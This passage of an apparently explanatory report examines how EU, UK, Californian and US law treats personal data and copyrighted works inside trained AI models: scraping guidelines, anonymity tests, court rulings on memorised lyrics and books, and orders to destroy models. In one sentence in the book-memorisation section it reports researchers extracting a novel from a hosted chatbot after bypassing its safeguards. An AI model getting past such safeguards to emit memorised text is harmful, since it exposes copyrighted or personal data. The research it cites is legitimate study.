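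The draft does not cover organisations that scrape data only to supply it to others and don't plan to train models themselves. Common Crawl appears to be one. The GDPR can still apply to such an organisation, but the EDPB doesn't explain what it should filter. EPIC, an American privacy group, objects that this leaves out data brokers, who build huge scraped datasets and sell them for many purposes. This gap matters because a curator can filter a page once for every model later trained on its dataset. EPIC also wants the EDPB to state more firmly that scraping for AI training is nearly always unlawful.

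Developers can partly close the gap by contract. The law firm Revera, in *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI*, advises them to agree with suppliers on sources, exclusions, audit rights and warranties. A company that pays for a dataset can realistically negotiate these terms, but someone who downloads a free one has little bargaining power.

### What developers should filter

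A controller needs a legal basis for using personal data. The EDPB thinks consent will rarely work for scraping, because the scraper usually has no contact with the people concerned. It adds that the absence of a robots.txt file does not amount to consent. Developers usually rely on legitimate interest instead, which requires that they have a lawful, specific interest, that the data is necessary for it, and that the interests of the people in the data do not outweigh it.

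Filtering helps meet the last two conditions. Before collecting data, the developer should decide what it needs and exclude sites that object to scraping or that typically contain data about children or other sensitive material. During and after collection, it should filter out data that a program can recognise by its format, such as phone numbers. The Apertus team used a filter of this kind to replace email addresses and bank account numbers.

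The EDPB also suggests that a developer keep an opt-out list, which people could join before the developer collects their data. Its earlier *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) proposed leaving a reasonable interval between collecting data and training on it, to give people time to exercise their rights. Removing the member's page during that interval would take little work beyond finding it, but she would have to know that the developer had her page. The EDPB accepts that developers often can't notify people individually and may publish a notice on their own websites instead.

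An essay on Privacy World, a blog run by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, objects that the EDPB expects a company crawling the web without narrow criteria to apply precise exclusions beforehand, even though it admits the company can't know in advance what it will collect. The objection is strongest for a page like the member's, where a sentence about illness appears on a site about sport. It is weaker for whole categories of site, which a developer can exclude without reading every page.

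### Health data and the comparison with search engines

Stricter rules apply to information about the member's illness because health is one of the GDPR's special categories of data, which also include ethnic origin, political opinions and sexual orientation. Article 9 prohibits using such data unless an exception applies. As the EDPB noted in its 2024 opinion, the EU's top court has held that if an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, a single sensitive item makes the whole operation unlawful without an exception. Taken literally, this ruling means her page could be enough to make a web dataset of billions of pages unlawful. Jameson writes in *Mind the gap* that none of the exceptions applies neatly to model development.

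The EDPB looks for a way out in *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment about search engines. The court held that the prohibition applies to a search engine only within its operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the operator has to act when someone asks it to remove a result that appears in a search for their name. The EDPB thinks this reasoning may extend to a developer that meets four conditions:

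- its processing resembles a search engine's in relevant ways
- it collects sensitive data only incidentally and without intending to
- it can't reliably tell beforehand whether it will collect such data
- it takes the measures within its power to stop the data from spreading

The last condition comes with duties at four stages. Before collection, the developer sets criteria and filters to keep sensitive data out. After collection, it deletes any sensitive data it finds, and it should also delete data on request if the person plausibly indicates that the data is sensitive. During development, it tests the model's resistance to privacy attacks and adds output filters. Once the model is in use, the controller running it monitors the output and immediately blocks any sensitive data that appears, for example by strengthening the filters.

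The draft mentions unlearning only at this last stage, as something to consider in the longer term. The EDPB says that personal data currently "cannot be easily deleted from a model". If unlearning methods can one day guarantee the deletion of specific data, they may provide an alternative to output filters or retraining. That guarantee would be hard to provide if the developer did not plan for deletion before training.

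The draft also leaves open who would do the unlearning. The duties after development fall on the controller that uses the model in a product. That controller may be a deployer with no access to the weights, who can add a filter but would depend on the developer for anything more.

Privacy World argues that the search engine comparison fails because output filters leave a person's data in the model's weights. A search engine can undo the harm to her by removing a result, and she can check that it has done so. The essay objects to counting output filters in a developer's favour when regulators weigh the developer's interests against the person's, because the filters are evidence of effort but do not reduce the intrusion.

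The contrast between removing a search result and filtering a model's output is less sharp than the essay suggests. Removing a search result leaves the original page online, and the search engine may still show it for other queries. An output filter that reliably blocked mentions of the member's illness would similarly leave the information in the model. But filters often fail when users rephrase a question, and anyone running an open-weight model can leave them off. A search engine applies the removal on its own servers for everyone, so the comparison works better for hosted chatbots than for published weights.

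### When a model counts as anonymous

All of these duties assume that a model can contain personal data. The Irish regulator, which supervises many large technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland, asked the EDPB in September 2024 whether this is true. The EDPB replied in Opinion 28/2024 that training can leave personal data in a model's parameters, even if the model has no readable records. Regulators therefore have to examine each model to decide whether it is anonymous.

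The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood of extracting their personal data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. A model built to supply personal data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can't qualify.

Regulators have to consider every means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people from a model, given the cost, time and technology available. They may therefore expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a company's employees can use. The tests should cover known attacks, including attempts to find out whether a person's data was used in training and attempts to make the model repeat its training text. The EDPB warns that passing such tests is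 evidence only that the model resists the attacks tested.

The developer also has to document its sources, its filtering, its tests and who carried them out. If a regulator can't confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures, it can conclude that the developer breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. This reverses the usual burden of proof in unlearning research, where an edit often counts as successful until somebody recovers the material.

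In July 2026 the EDPB also published draft guidelines on anonymisation in general. Secure Privacy's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for generative AI* summarises their test as whether someone can isolate a person's record, link records together or infer information about a person. Regulators would apply this test separately to each relevant organisation. The same model weights might then be personal data for a developer that still has the training set, but anonymous for a company that has no realistic means of identifying anyone.

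Organisations could also start with a simplified assessment and refine it by considering the context. The simplified assessment may treat some anonymous information as personal, but it offers more certainty, according to IAPP's *EDPB discusses focuses in draft anonymization, AI web scraping guidelines*. A developer that publishes weights would gain little from considering the context, since it can't know who will hold the weights or what other information those people have.

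### Models trained unlawfully

If a developer broke the law when training a model, regulators can fine the developer, temporarily restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase the part of the dataset that it used unlawfully. If erasing only that part is impossible, they can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, if that is proportionate. In judging proportionality, they may consider whether the developer could remedy the violation another way, such as by retraining the model.

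Regulators may also consider how serious the breach was, how much data it involved, and whether a remedy is technically and financially feasible. A regulator could hardly justify destroying a model that cost $300 million because of one sports club page. But this means that the more a model costs to retrain, the stronger its developer's argument against retraining it. A developer that trained with SISA, a method that makes removal cheaper, would have a weaker argument.

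National regulators have wide discretion here. Euronews (2024) quoted Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign network European Digital Rights, warning that this discretion could lead to inconsistent enforcement. National laws also differ. Italy's data protection code, for example, forbids using data processed in breach of the rules.

According to the EDPB, if a company deploys a model that it trained unlawfully and that still contains personal data, an order to delete that data also stops the company from using the data in the product. Without such an order, regulators decide case by case whether the earlier breach makes the later use unlawful.

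A company that deploys another developer's model is responsible for its own use of it. Regulators should ask whether the company checked appropriately that the developer hadn't trained the model unlawfully. The company should look at where the data came from, for example whether it came from a data breach, and whether a court or regulator has found against the developer. A small firm building a low-risk product would not have to investigate as thoroughly as one handling sensitive records. Under Article 19, the developer may have to tell deployers about erased data. Swiss AI's promised file of hash values would have served a similar purpose, but only for deployers who downloaded it.

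If a developer trains a model unlawfully but makes it anonymous before anyone deploys it, the GDPR doesn't apply to running the model, so the unlawful training shouldn't affect its later use. The GDPR still applies to personal data that users type in. Regulators can still punish the original breach and intervene over the anonymisation, and the developer has to prove that the model is anonymous.

### Could weight editing make a model anonymous?

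Removing the member's page from a model would not make the model anonymous, because it may still contain data about everyone else. A developer that has already trained on personal data it had no right to use may want to edit its model, because editing costs much less than retraining. But to make the model anonymous, it would have to remove personal data about everyone in the training set, so its forget set would have to include every page about an identifiable person. A developer that could compile such a list could also use it to filter the data and train again.

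Material edited out of a model can also be recovered. Deeb and Roger's retraining brought back most of the facts they had edited out, and in other tests attackers often extracted single facts with prompts alone. Neither risk is close to insignificant. Further training is also cheap enough that a regulator could reasonably treat it as a means someone is likely to use.

A developer could rule out some attacks by outsiders by keeping the weights private, but the EDPB's test also covers the means available to the developer itself, as controller. If it has kept the original training data or an unedited copy of the model, it may be able to identify people easily. It would probably have to delete these as well, which would also destroy much of the evidence that the edit worked.

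Editing a model too heavily can itself reveal what was in the training data, as the MUSE experiments showed. The EDPB lists finding out whether a person was in the data as one kind of attack, so a model could fail the test even if it never repeats anything about that person.

Average results are not enough either, because the likelihood must be insignificant for each person. Sampling has the same limits here as in a search of a filtered dataset. If a developer tested 3,000 randomly chosen people out of a million and extracted nothing, the attack could still work on about 1,000 of the others. Those might well include people with unusual names or with pages that appear many times, so a developer should test these groups separately.

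Methods that act before a model is fully trained have better prospects than editing it afterwards. The EDPB attaches particular importance to privacy-preserving techniques during training, such as differential privacy. Distillation, which trains a new model to imitate the edited one, might also help. But if the developer reuses the unlawfully processed pages for this, it is processing the personal data again and needs a legal basis for that too.

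In principle, a model trained unlawfully could therefore be deployed lawfully, but current weight-editing methods are unlikely to make this possible for a large language model trained on the web.

### Hamburg's view that models store no personal data

Hamburg's data protection authority had reached a different conclusion from the EDPB's in a discussion paper published in July 2024, five months before Opinion 28/2024. It argued that large language models don't store personal data, because training breaks text into tokens and the model keeps only mathematical relationships between them. A name split into fragments, it said, reveals nothing about a person. The authority acknowledged that attackers can sometimes extract training data but did not think this made the model itself personal data.

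If this is right, holding a model is not processing under the GDPR, and nobody has a right to have data erased from the weights. The member could still make requests about the training data or about what a chatbot says about her. A developer that trained a model unlawfully could face penalties, but this would not make it unlawful for others to use the model. Every large language model would then be treated the way the EDPB treats only models proven to be anonymous, and weight editing would be voluntary.

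The argument from tokens is the weakest part of Hamburg's position. A compressed file doesn't contain readable names either, but anyone with the right program can recover them. The important question is whether someone can get the information out, and models have reproduced long passages of their training text almost word for word. Hamburg's position is stronger for the many pages that appeared only once in training and that the model can't reproduce. For those, the weights may retain nothing that anyone could connect with a person. The EDPB's case-by-case approach allows for this possibility but requires the developer to prove it.

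### What developers told the UK regulator

The UK has kept its own version of the GDPR since leaving the EU. In 2024 its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), ran a series of consultations on generative AI, including one on how people can exercise their rights over data in models. That consultation received 28 responses, 11 of them from the creative industries. The ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* summarises the arguments.

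Developers and industry groups mostly said that retraining a model to erase someone's data would be impractical or technically impossible. They preferred to handle correction and erasure in the finished product, especially with output filters. One large developer argued that deployers should be mainly responsible for people's rights. Some trade bodies added that data in a model isn't personal data if the developer can't tell whom it relates to.

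Creative businesses said that developers are primarily responsible. Civil society groups said that a developer unable to respect people's rights is acting unlawfully and should retrain on compliant data. They also doubted that filters would stop users who try to get around them. Many respondents mentioned machine unlearning, mainly as a theoretical possibility.

The developers' argument about cost is sound for an individual request but much weaker for the next model they train from scratch, because leaving out the pages of everyone who has asked would then cost little. The argument for putting deployers in charge is partly sensible, because they control the product that people use. But a deployer using a hosted model usually can't remove anything from the training data or the weights.

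The ICO did not accept that filters are enough, since "they do not actually remove the data from the model". It said organisations need ways to handle requests about the training data, and about the model if it contains personal data. When a developer and a deployer are joint controllers, they have to agree which is better placed to respond. A company without effective tools for handling these requests may be processing data unlawfully, depending on its legal basis. The ICO also complained that developers had given it no clear, verifiable evidence of practical measures that would let people exercise their rights.

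A developer that relies on legitimate interest can refuse an erasure request if it has overriding grounds to keep processing the data, but it has to consider each request individually. It can't use this exemption to refuse a correction, so a person who can prove that a model has false information about her may have a stronger claim than one who wants true information removed.

On 12 December 2024, the ICO published its conclusions in *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people* (2024), criticising a serious lack of transparency about training data across the industry. In 2025 it began supervising 11 large developers, according to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026). It chose them based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the UK market and their use of higher-risk data. It paused its work with one of them, xAI, after opening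 a formal investigation into the company's Grok chatbot.

In October 2026 the ICO announced that the other ten had changed their practices or promised to. They are Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ICO expects developers to have a lawful basis for training on personal data, tell people clearly what they do with it, let people exercise their rights, and show that their safeguards materially reduce risk. The ICO was also concerned by growing evidence that people can extract training data from models, including passwords and email signatures.

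The published examples are mostly about documentation. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*, Anthropic updated its privacy policy for people who don't use its products, and Apple said it would describe its safety measures and exclusion filters. Neither commits the company to removing anyone's data from a trained model. Heaton (2026) notes in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* that the ICO accepts such removal remains an open problem.

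The ICO now acknowledges that current training practices make complying with UK law technically challenging, and it is raising the matter with the government. This is more cautious than its 2024 warning that companies without effective tools might be acting unlawfully. The government could fund better tools or clarify the existing duties. It could also change the law to match what developers can do, which would leave people such as the member with weaker rights.

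### Ireland and California

The Irish Data Protection Commission has focused on training data. In August 2024 it took X to court over the use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X agreed to stop using posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August that year, and the regulator announced no order to delete or change the model.

Meta delayed its plan to train on Europeans' public posts after the regulator intervened in 2024. In May 2025, the regulator said Meta's revised plan included several improvements, among them an easier objection form, longer notice, removal of identifying details, filtering of the training data and output filters. The regulator also required Meta to report on how well these measures worked. Because the regulator intervened before training, Meta could leave out the posts of people who objected in time. An objection form helps less when people learn about the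 training afterwards or when their details appear in someone else's post.

In California, AB 1008 settled the question that divided Hamburg and the EDPB. The law, which took effect in January 2025, provides that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output it. A company therefore can't avoid California's privacy law by pointing out that a model stores numbers instead of records.

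But the state's right to deletion is much narrower than this definition. It covers only information that a business collected from the person making the request, and it excludes a broad class of publicly available information. Someone whose chatbot conversations went into training might be able to use it. The sports club member probably couldn't, because the developer took her details from a public website, not from her. AB 1008 also doesn't specify how a business should delete information from a model, or whether an edit or an output filter would be enough.

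### Who has to do what, and when

In the EU, responsibility depends on which organisation decides how to use the data at each stage. The table shows how this works under the EDPB's opinion and draft guidelines when the scraper, developer and deployer are separate organisations acting as separate controllers. Some of the measures are strict duties, while others help a developer justify its use of the data.

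| Stage | Scraper or dataset curator | Model developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Needs its own legal basis; handles requests about its dataset; tells known recipients about erasures | Needs its own legal basis; excludes sites that object; filters personal data; deletes sensitive data it finds | Checks where the data came from if it plans to fine-tune the model |
| During training | Not in principle responsible for the developer's re-use | Limits memorisation; tests resistance to extraction; documents the results | Takes on the developer's duties for any fine-tuning it does |
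| After training | Continues to handle requests about its dataset | Handles requests about its data and about any personal data in the model; tells deployers about erasures where possible; considers unlearning | Checks whether the developer trained the model lawfully; monitors output; blocks personal data that appears |

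## Copyright rulings and orders to destroy trained models

Hamburg's data protection authority and the EDPB disagree about whether a model contains the personal data it was trained on. Courts face a similar question in copyright cases about songs, books and photographs. If the weights contain a copy of a work, whoever trains, hosts or distributes the model may need the owner's permission, and removing the work from the weights could end the infringement. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich gave seemingly opposite answers one week apart.

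### Nine songs in ChatGPT

GEMA, which manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs. The songs include the pop hit "Atemlos", Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken" and several children's songs. Both sides agreed that the lyrics were in the training data of GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

GEMA's lawyers used plain questions to ask ChatGPT for the lyrics of nine songs, without web search, so the text had to come from the model. For five songs, ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics. For the other four, it got part of a verse or the refrain right and made up other lines.

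OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked these answers. To show that users can do this, it gave ChatGPT a riddle of 13 small tasks, such as finding another word for "without breath" and multiplying six by six, which together produced lines from two of the songs. The judges accepted that users can provoke an output, but they thought the riddle supported GEMA, because GEMA's lawyers had needed little more than a song's title to get the lyrics.

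On 11 November 2025, the Munich court LG München I ruled in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* that the weights contain the lyrics in reproducible form, which makes them a copy. Under German law, a copy is any physical fixation that can make a work perceptible to the senses, directly or with technical help.

OpenAI said its models store no specific texts and only reflect patterns learned from all the training data, much as Hamburg's authority argued about names. The judges thought it made no difference whether this was called storing, copying or reflecting, as long as the lyrics could be extracted. They compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards part of a recording, and to a type of JPEG file that scatters an image's information. GEMA therefore didn't have to show where in the weights the lyrics were.

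The judges also ruled that four lines of Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", 15 words in all, were original enough to be protected as part of a work. A developer that removed most of a song from a model could therefore still infringe copyright with what remained.

### Preparing data and memorising it

OpenAI relied on section 44b of the German Copyright Act, the exception for text and data mining also at issue in Kneschke's case against LAION. The judges divided the making and use of a model into three phases: assembling the dataset, training on it, and answering users. The exception covers copies made in the first phase, because they only prepare works for analysis. Learning grammar or common word choices from lyrics is also analysis. But weights that hold the lyrics themselves serve no further analysis, so the exception does not cover them.

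The judges added that if developers cannot prevent memorisation with current technology, the exception doesn't cover training on protected works. They didn't need this point to rule for GEMA, and a higher court may well reject it. If it stands, developers would have to license protected works or filter them out before training.

A developer can honour every opt-out when collecting data and still infringe with the trained model. OpenAI said it had respected robots.txt, and that the lyrics came from pages that either had no robots.txt file or had one that did not block CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. The judges did not treat the lack of a block as consent, since someone who puts lyrics online need not expect a model to memorise them.

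### Why the developer was responsible

The judges held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's output because it had used them as training data, prepared the dataset, run the training and designed the models. OpenAI had argued that users were responsible for what ChatGPT wrote. Users can become responsible if they provoke an infringing output, but GEMA's questions were too simple to have determined the answers. OpenAI was still responsible even though the lyrics may have reached it through Common Crawl.

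For the copies in the weights, the judges gave the shorter reason that the defendants provide the models. The same reason could also apply to a company that hosts somebody else's open-weight model in Germany, but the case did not test this because both defendants belong to the group that trained the models.

OpenAI also told the court that current research offered no way to make a model unlearn specific content. It opposed an immediate ban and asked for six months to comply. The judges refused because GEMA had sent a formal warning a year earlier and OpenAI had said that training a new model takes six months, so it could already have retrained or bought a licence. They found OpenAI at least negligent, because a 2021 study had found more than 600 verbatim passages of training data in GPT-2, and OpenAI had confirmed them.

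The judges banned OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics in its models or its answers, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. OpenAI also has to disclose its related revenue and pay damages. The judges dismissed a claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them (Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025).

GEMA did not ask the court to order the models destroyed. If it had, OpenAI could have argued that destruction was disproportionate. The German Copyright Act allows that defence against destruction but not against a ban on further copying. But if OpenAI can't edit a model to comply with a ban, it may have to retrain the model anyway.

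### Getty Images and Stable Diffusion

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion. It dropped its claim about copying during training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It also dropped its copyright claim about the generated pictures after Stability blocked the prompts that produced them, so that part of the dispute ended without a ruling on the weights.

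This left a claim of secondary infringement. UK law forbids importing or dealing in an "infringing copy", and Getty argued that the model was one. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument in the High Court's *Getty Images v Stability AI* judgment of 4 November 2025. She accepted that an intangible thing such as a file of weights can be an "article" under the law. But she held that the model was not an infringing copy because it does not store or reproduce Getty's pictures, according to the summary on Mondaq. The copying involved in training did not change this. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim, limited to early versions of Stable Diffusion, according to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*.

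The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Burges Salmon points out that Getty never claimed that Stable Diffusion stored copies of its works. GEMA did claim this about the lyrics, and used ChatGPT's answers as evidence. The London judge did not have to decide how the law would treat a model proven to have memorised a photograph, and her reasoning does not rule out a claim based on such proof.

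### What an edit would change

If the Munich court is right, an edit that removed the lyrics from the weights would end the infringement there. An output filter could satisfy the ban on reproducing the lyrics in answers, but it would leave the copy in the model. Complying by editing would cost OpenAI much less than retraining.

But the edit would have to make the lyrics unrecoverable from the model's weights. The judges said that a copy can exist even if perceiving it takes special knowledge, such as full access to the model's parameters. If OpenAI edited the model so that it no longer gave the lyrics in answer to simple questions, but researchers could still recover them from the weights, GEMA could argue that the copy was still there. Many of the editing methods tested so far would be open to that objection.

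If a model stores no copies of the works it was trained on, as the London court saw it, editing the model can't remove any. Liability then depends on where and how the developer copied works for training, which an edit can't change, and on the pictures the model produces, which a filter can often block.

Getty argues on appeal that the model is an infringing copy because making its weights in the UK would have been an infringement, even if the weights contain none of its pictures. If the court agrees, editing the model would not help, because the edited model would still have come from the same training. Stability would therefore need permission or a new model.

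| Why the weights might infringe | Edit that fully removes the work | Output filter | New model trained without the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| They hold a memorised copy (Munich court) | Ends the infringement in the weights | Leaves it in place | Ends it, unless the model learns the text from another source |
| Only if they store a copy, which nobody alleged (London court) | Nothing to remove | Useful for outputs only | Not needed for the weights |
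| Making them in the UK would have infringed (Getty's argument) | No help | No help | Ends it |

Where a model runs may matter as much as what it contains. Taylor Wessing (2026), analysing what would happen if Getty won, notes that only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion brings the weights into the UK. The web version runs on servers abroad, so a Getty win would presumably not affect it. The Munich ruling's ban on storing the lyrics likewise applies only to infrastructure in Germany, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, though its ban on showing them to German users applies wherever the servers are. Developers of open-weight models are less able to avoid these rules, because other people decide where to store the copies.

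### The appeals and a second Munich ruling

Neither judgment is final. OpenAI's case was pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich as of September 2026. Meanwhile, GEMA can enforce each of the two bans by depositing €200,000 as security. The London judge dealt with permission to appeal in December 2025, and Getty's case reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. No decision had been reported by early December 2026.

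GEMA won again on 31 July 2026, this time against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. The judges banned Suno from copying the works in question to train a model, even in the United States (LG München I, 2026). *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must also pay damages. According to *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026), the judges applied American law to the training and found that Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by getting around its download restrictions. They again held that the model contains the works it memorised. The same chamber of the court decided both cases, so the second ruling does not show that other German judges agree.

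The EU's Court of Justice could settle the matter for all member states. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) refers to the court's case C-250/25, in which a Hungarian publisher is suing Google over chatbot answers that draw on its news articles. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that, in what appears to be the same case, an adviser to the court has suggested that Google could be liable when Gemini's answers infringe copyright. This advice does not bind the judges. A ruling limited to answers would encourage output filters, while one that also covered the weights would give developers a reason to edit or retrain their models.

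### Fair use in the United States

American courts have mostly asked whether training is fair use, a defence that depends on factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the work. Two federal judges in California ruled on this in June 2025.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books that Anthropic had used to train its Claude models. Judge William Alsup held that training on the books and scanning purchased print books were fair use, but that downloading more than seven million pirated books and keeping them as a permanent library was not.

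For the purposes of the ruling, Alsup assumed that the models retained compressed copies of the books, as the authors suing Anthropic claimed. He still found the training lawful. The authors had not alleged that any infringing text reached users, and Anthropic had put filtering software between the model and users. A Munich judge making the same assumption would probably have ruled that the weights contained copies not covered by any copyright exception. Alsup's approach gives a developer more reason to maintain an output filter than to edit the weights.

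Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, mainly because the 13 authors offered too little evidence that its Llama models harmed the market for their books. He wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Memorisation did not help the authors' case much, because Meta's expert could not get any of the models to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the authors' books.

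In September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that ROSS Intelligence had no fair-use defence for training a legal search tool on case summaries from Westlaw, a competing service. The judges distinguished the tool from generative AI, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026), so the ruling does not settle whether training language models is fair use. ROSS had closed its service in early 2021, so there was no product left that a court could order it to edit.

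### How much of a book a model memorises

Whether a model contains a book is partly a matter of measurement. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They split books into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave a model the first 50 tokens of each, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

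p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each factor is the probability of the correct next token, given everything before it. For p to reach 50%, the model must assign the correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average. At 90% per token, p would be about 0.5%, or one success in nearly 200 attempts. Because the weights are public, the researchers could calculate p directly instead of generating thousands of answers.

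The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 had at least an even chance of reproducing these continuations for about 42% of the first Harry Potter novel. The largest version of the first Llama, released 17 months earlier, reached only about 4%. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta, the newer model's figure was 0.13%. In a later version of the paper, Llama 3.1 generated almost the whole Harry Potter novel from its first line. But most of the models tested had not memorised most of the books.

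The same weights could therefore be a copy of one book and not of another. One case is hard to decide for thousands of authors, because a judge may need a separate measurement for each book. A developer could also concentrate on the few works its model has memorised most heavily. Famous books are probably at greatest risk of memorisation because so many websites copy and quote them, so removing a pirated collection such as Books3 would not be enough to keep them out.

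The measurements do not directly test infringement. The researchers prompted the model with 50 tokens from the book itself, whereas GEMA's lawyers needed only a song's title. But the researchers counted only exact continuations of 50 tokens, while the Munich judges protected a 15-word passage and accepted answers that mixed real lyrics with invented ones.

Hosted models can memorise books as well. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered about 96% of the same Harry Potter novel from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, but only about 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue. The safeguards that helped Anthropic in Alsup's court kept the text from ordinary users but did not remove it from the model.

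### What the Anthropic settlement destroyed

After Alsup's ruling, Anthropic faced a trial over its library of pirated books. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringes. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books, and the court gave the settlement final approval in July 2026.

The settlement also requires Anthropic to destroy the files it downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. Anthropic must certify the destruction. It does not have to destroy, retrain or edit any model. This is consistent with the ruling, in which Alsup found fault with Anthropic's library of pirated books but not with the training.

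The agreement covers only past conduct and does not release claims about what the models produce. An author could still sue if Claude reproduced their book. Anthropic can meet its obligations by deleting files, which is far easier to do and check than removing half a million books from a model's weights.

### Requests to destroy models

In its 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft, The New York Times asked the court to order the destruction of all GPT and other language models, and all training sets, that incorporate its work. The case has since been combined with suits by many authors and publishers. Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026) shows that the combined suits were still pending in November 2026.

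The request relies on section 503(b) of the US Copyright Act, which lets a court order the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies and of articles that can be used to reproduce them. Congress listed moulds, master tapes and film negatives as examples. A model that had memorised a work could be both a copy and a means of making copies. The US Copyright Office supported part of this argument in a draft report published in May 2025. It found a strong case that copying a model's weights can infringe copyright when they have memorised a work. In 2024 Judge William Orrick allowed a group of artists to pursue a similar claim about Stable Diffusion, but he has not decided whether it is true.

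Even if the Times wins, the judge does not have to order destruction. OpenAI could argue that destroying a model used by hundreds of millions of people is excessive when the newspaper's articles make up a tiny part of its training data. It could also propose editing the model as an "other reasonable disposition". The Times would then want to test whether the articles had been removed, and OpenAI would have to explain why it told the Munich court that unlearning was impossible.

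### Models built on wrongly obtained data

US companies have already had to destroy models for violating privacy and consumer protection rules, rather than copyright. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) negotiated the best-known orders.

Everalbum ran the photo storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and kept their pictures after they closed their accounts. Everalbum had also combined faces from users' photographs with public datasets to develop face recognition technology. Under a settlement announced in January 2021, it had to delete the pictures from closed accounts, the numerical descriptions of faces made without consent, and any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with its users' biometric data.

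In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The government alleged that WW had collected children's data without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. WW had to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any models or algorithms built with it. Both sides had agreed to these terms, so the federal court that entered the order did not have to weigh destruction against other remedies.

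The pharmacy chain Rite Aid deployed face recognition from outside suppliers to look for suspected shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that the system falsely identified many customers. The 2023 settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. It also required the company to delete the images it had collected and any models or algorithms derived from them, and to instruct third parties that had received any of this material to do the same. A company that deploys a system it did not develop can therefore be required to tell other companies to delete their copies.

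The FTC checked compliance mainly through paperwork. Everalbum, for example, had to confirm the deletions in statements sworn under penalty of perjury, and faced civil penalties of up to $43,280 for each violation of the order. The companies also had to report to the FTC and keep records for inspection. None of the orders required an attack test on a model. This is reasonable when a company has to destroy the whole model, because an inspector only needs to check whether the model still exists, not what information remains in it. However, a sworn statement can't rule out that the company overlooked a copy on one of its servers.

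An edit would not have met the terms of these orders. If Everalbum had edited every trace of a user out of its face recognition model, it would still have developed the model partly with that user's photographs. Distilling the model into a new one would probably not have helped, because the new model would have learned from the old one. The company could start again with data it was allowed to use. If it had used a design such as SISA, it might also have argued that it had to delete only the shard models trained on the affected photographs, but nobody seems to have tested this argument.

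The FTC's approach removes the benefit of breaking the rules as well as the data. This approach is easier to apply to a specialised model than to a general one. Ever's photographs were central to Everalbum's face recognition, while one person's page is a tiny part of a large language model's training data. If the FTC used the same wording for a language model, a developer could have to destroy the whole model because of a small amount of unlawfully obtained data. The companies also agreed to these orders, so none of them shows whether a judge would impose such a penalty on a company that resisted.

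### Edits and filters as remedies

No court or agency is known to have accepted a weight edit as a remedy for copyright infringement or unlawful data collection. The Munich judges pointed OpenAI to retraining and licences, the Anthropic settlement left the models unchanged, and the FTC required whole models to be deleted. EU regulators can order a developer to erase unlawfully processed data or a whole model, but they have not endorsed weight edits either.

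Courts have accepted output filters. Universal Music and other publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics in 2023. In January 2025, Judge Eumi Lee approved an agreement in which Anthropic promised to keep its existing safeguards against reproducing lyrics and apply them to future models while the case continued. A filter suits both sides at this stage because the publishers can test it from outside and the developer doesn't have to alter its model. The agreement did not settle whether the training was lawful.

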